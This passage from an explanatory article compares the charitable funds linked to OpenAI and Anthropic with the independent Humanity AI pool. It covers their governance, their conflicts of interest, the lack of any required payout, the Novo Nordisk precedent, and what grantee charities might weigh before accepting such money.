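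The conditions also left nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors on the company's board, and some of them have other business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* points out that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Adam D'Angelo, another director, holds shares in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier. These interests could matter if a grantee investigated OpenAI's contracts, though they don't affect a grant to a legal aid office.

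### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and promised it 5% of the company, subject to stockholders' approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI.

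Anthropic has since transferred the shares. Its final prospectus, filed on 19 November, records the transfer of 846,840,960 shares, according to *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. They were worth about $70.3 billion at the offering price of $83. No account of the stockholders' vote appears to be public, but Anthropic had made their approval a condition, so the completed transfer implies that they gave it.

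Anthropic's board may also add up to another 2% of the company to the fund, but doesn't have to, once the share price reaches $124.50, which is 50% above the offering price. The next threshold is 50% higher, at $186.75. To meet a threshold, the shares must close above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and their average over the last ten days must also be above it. If the board added the full 2% at the first threshold, the fund would hold roughly $148 billion, more than twice its starting value.

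The fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, which is a fair reason. But an owner can normally change the rules of its LLC or dissolve it. Unless Anthropic adopts binding rules against this, the fund is not an irrevocable endowment.

For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, has the power to elect most of that board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Once the board approves governance rules for the fund, four initial managers will take over these decisions: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust. The first three co-founded Anthropic, so the handover could make control of the fund less independent.

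Shah's position also creates an ordinary conflict of interest. He is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity that could be a strong candidate for a grant, and he should stay out of any decision about funding it. Anthropic plans to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. It could easily add managers from outside the company.

Anthropic has promised that none of the shares in the fund will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country. This limit is useful, especially for a company that has given $40 million to Public First Action, but Anthropic can still make political gifts from its other money. If it enforces the promise strictly, it may have to put restrictions on its grants to charities that lobby, which are the groups that most need unrestricted money.

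The wider total that Anthropic advertises is less secure than the fund. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company's figure as roughly 20% of its shares for the public good, including the co-founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations. The prospectus describes the co-founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to 日本時事新聞. The matching programme cost $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6% of operating expenses, but employees choose where their own donations go, so a housing charity cannot budget for that money.

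### The three structures compared

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public charity | LLC wholly owned by Anthropic | Project of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors |
| Resources | About 26% of OpenAI | 5% of Anthropic, which could rise | $500 million over five years |
| Who controls grants | A board of 11, nine of them company directors | Anthropic's board, then four managers, three of them co-founders | The pool and its sponsor, with no leading AI developer among the founders |
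| Required payout | None | None | None for the pool itself, but most of its donors must pay out about 5% a year |
| Required disclosure | Public tax return, including most grants above $5,000 | No list of grants; investors must learn of anything material | The sponsor's public tax return |
| Lobbying and politics | Charity limits | No fund shares may pay for either | Charity limits |
| Can a company take the money back? | No, charitable assets must stay charitable | Depends on rules not yet published | No company supplies it |

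The OpenAI Foundation has the stronger legal protection of the two company-linked funds. An attorney general can take its directors to court if they misuse charitable assets. Its tax returns should also show the grant amounts missing from its list of 2025 recipients, though a charity can file almost eleven months after the year ends. No comparable outside body supervises the grants from Anthropic's fund. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the report doesn't have to name grantees.

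Humanity AI is the most independent of the three and by far the smallest. It averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend in the year starting in March 2026.

### The case for tying charity to the company

OpenAI defends its structure by arguing that the nonprofit can give more as the business grows. The nonprofit also has rights to further shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. Anthropic makes much the same argument for its fund. The California foundations' early sales show what a charity can lose by ending its financial tie to a company.

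The usual example of a foundation that controls a company is Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation gives away more than a billion dollars a year, mostly for science and health, and its wealth grew enormously as the company's drugs succeeded. American law makes such control difficult for a private foundation, because the foundation and its insiders together generally may not own more than 20% of a company's voting stock. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity.

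Critics told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Novo Nordisk Foundation differs from the OpenAI Foundation in having a fully independent board and a record of large, predictable grants. The difference in independence narrowed in November 2025, when Novo Nordisk's shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former head of the company, to chair the company as well. The overlap is still smaller than at OpenAI, where the company and its foundation share nine directors. The difference in predictability remains clearer, since the OpenAI Foundation made its first large grants only in December 2025.

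Novo Nordisk also shows the risk of relying on one company. Its shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. The foundation could keep making grants partly because its holding company also owns a large portfolio of other investments.

The OpenAI Foundation could build up such a portfolio by selling its ordinary stake. Aguilar and Bracy point out that it would still control the company's board through its special share. If it could sell half of its $167 billion in holdings at full value and put the proceeds in safe investments, a 60% fall in OpenAI's value would leave it with about $117 billion instead of $67 billion, while a doubling would leave it with about $250 billion instead of $334 billion. It couldn't sell that much quickly, and a large sale would push down the price. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition has said it will press for this kind of diversification.

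Growth in the Foundation's assets also doesn't help grantees until the money is paid out. The Foundation's planned $1 billion is far below what the 5% rule would require of a private foundation its size. OpenAI's structure could produce far more for charity in the long run, and a foundation may sensibly wait while its main asset is growing quickly. But without a payout rule, the directors can keep waiting indefinitely. They could address this by setting their own modest minimum, such as 2% a year, and raising it once the shares are easy to sell.

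The other argument for company money is that groups are poorer without it. The average grant in the latest People-First round could pay for several staff in a small charity. Humanity AI cannot replace that money for every group, and its rules exclude many ordinary service providers. A food bank with no position on AI law would lose a lot of money by refusing a grant, and it has little need for the independence it would gain.

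A group that expects to testify on the next AI bill has a harder choice. It could take the money, publish the amount and terms on the day it signs, keep its total funding from AI companies below a tenth of its budget, and ask for full payment upfront. The company would give up almost nothing by agreeing to these rules, so the group could learn something from its response. The rules would not stop legislators from wondering about the grant, and a group whose influence depends mainly on having no ties to the industry may still be better off refusing it.
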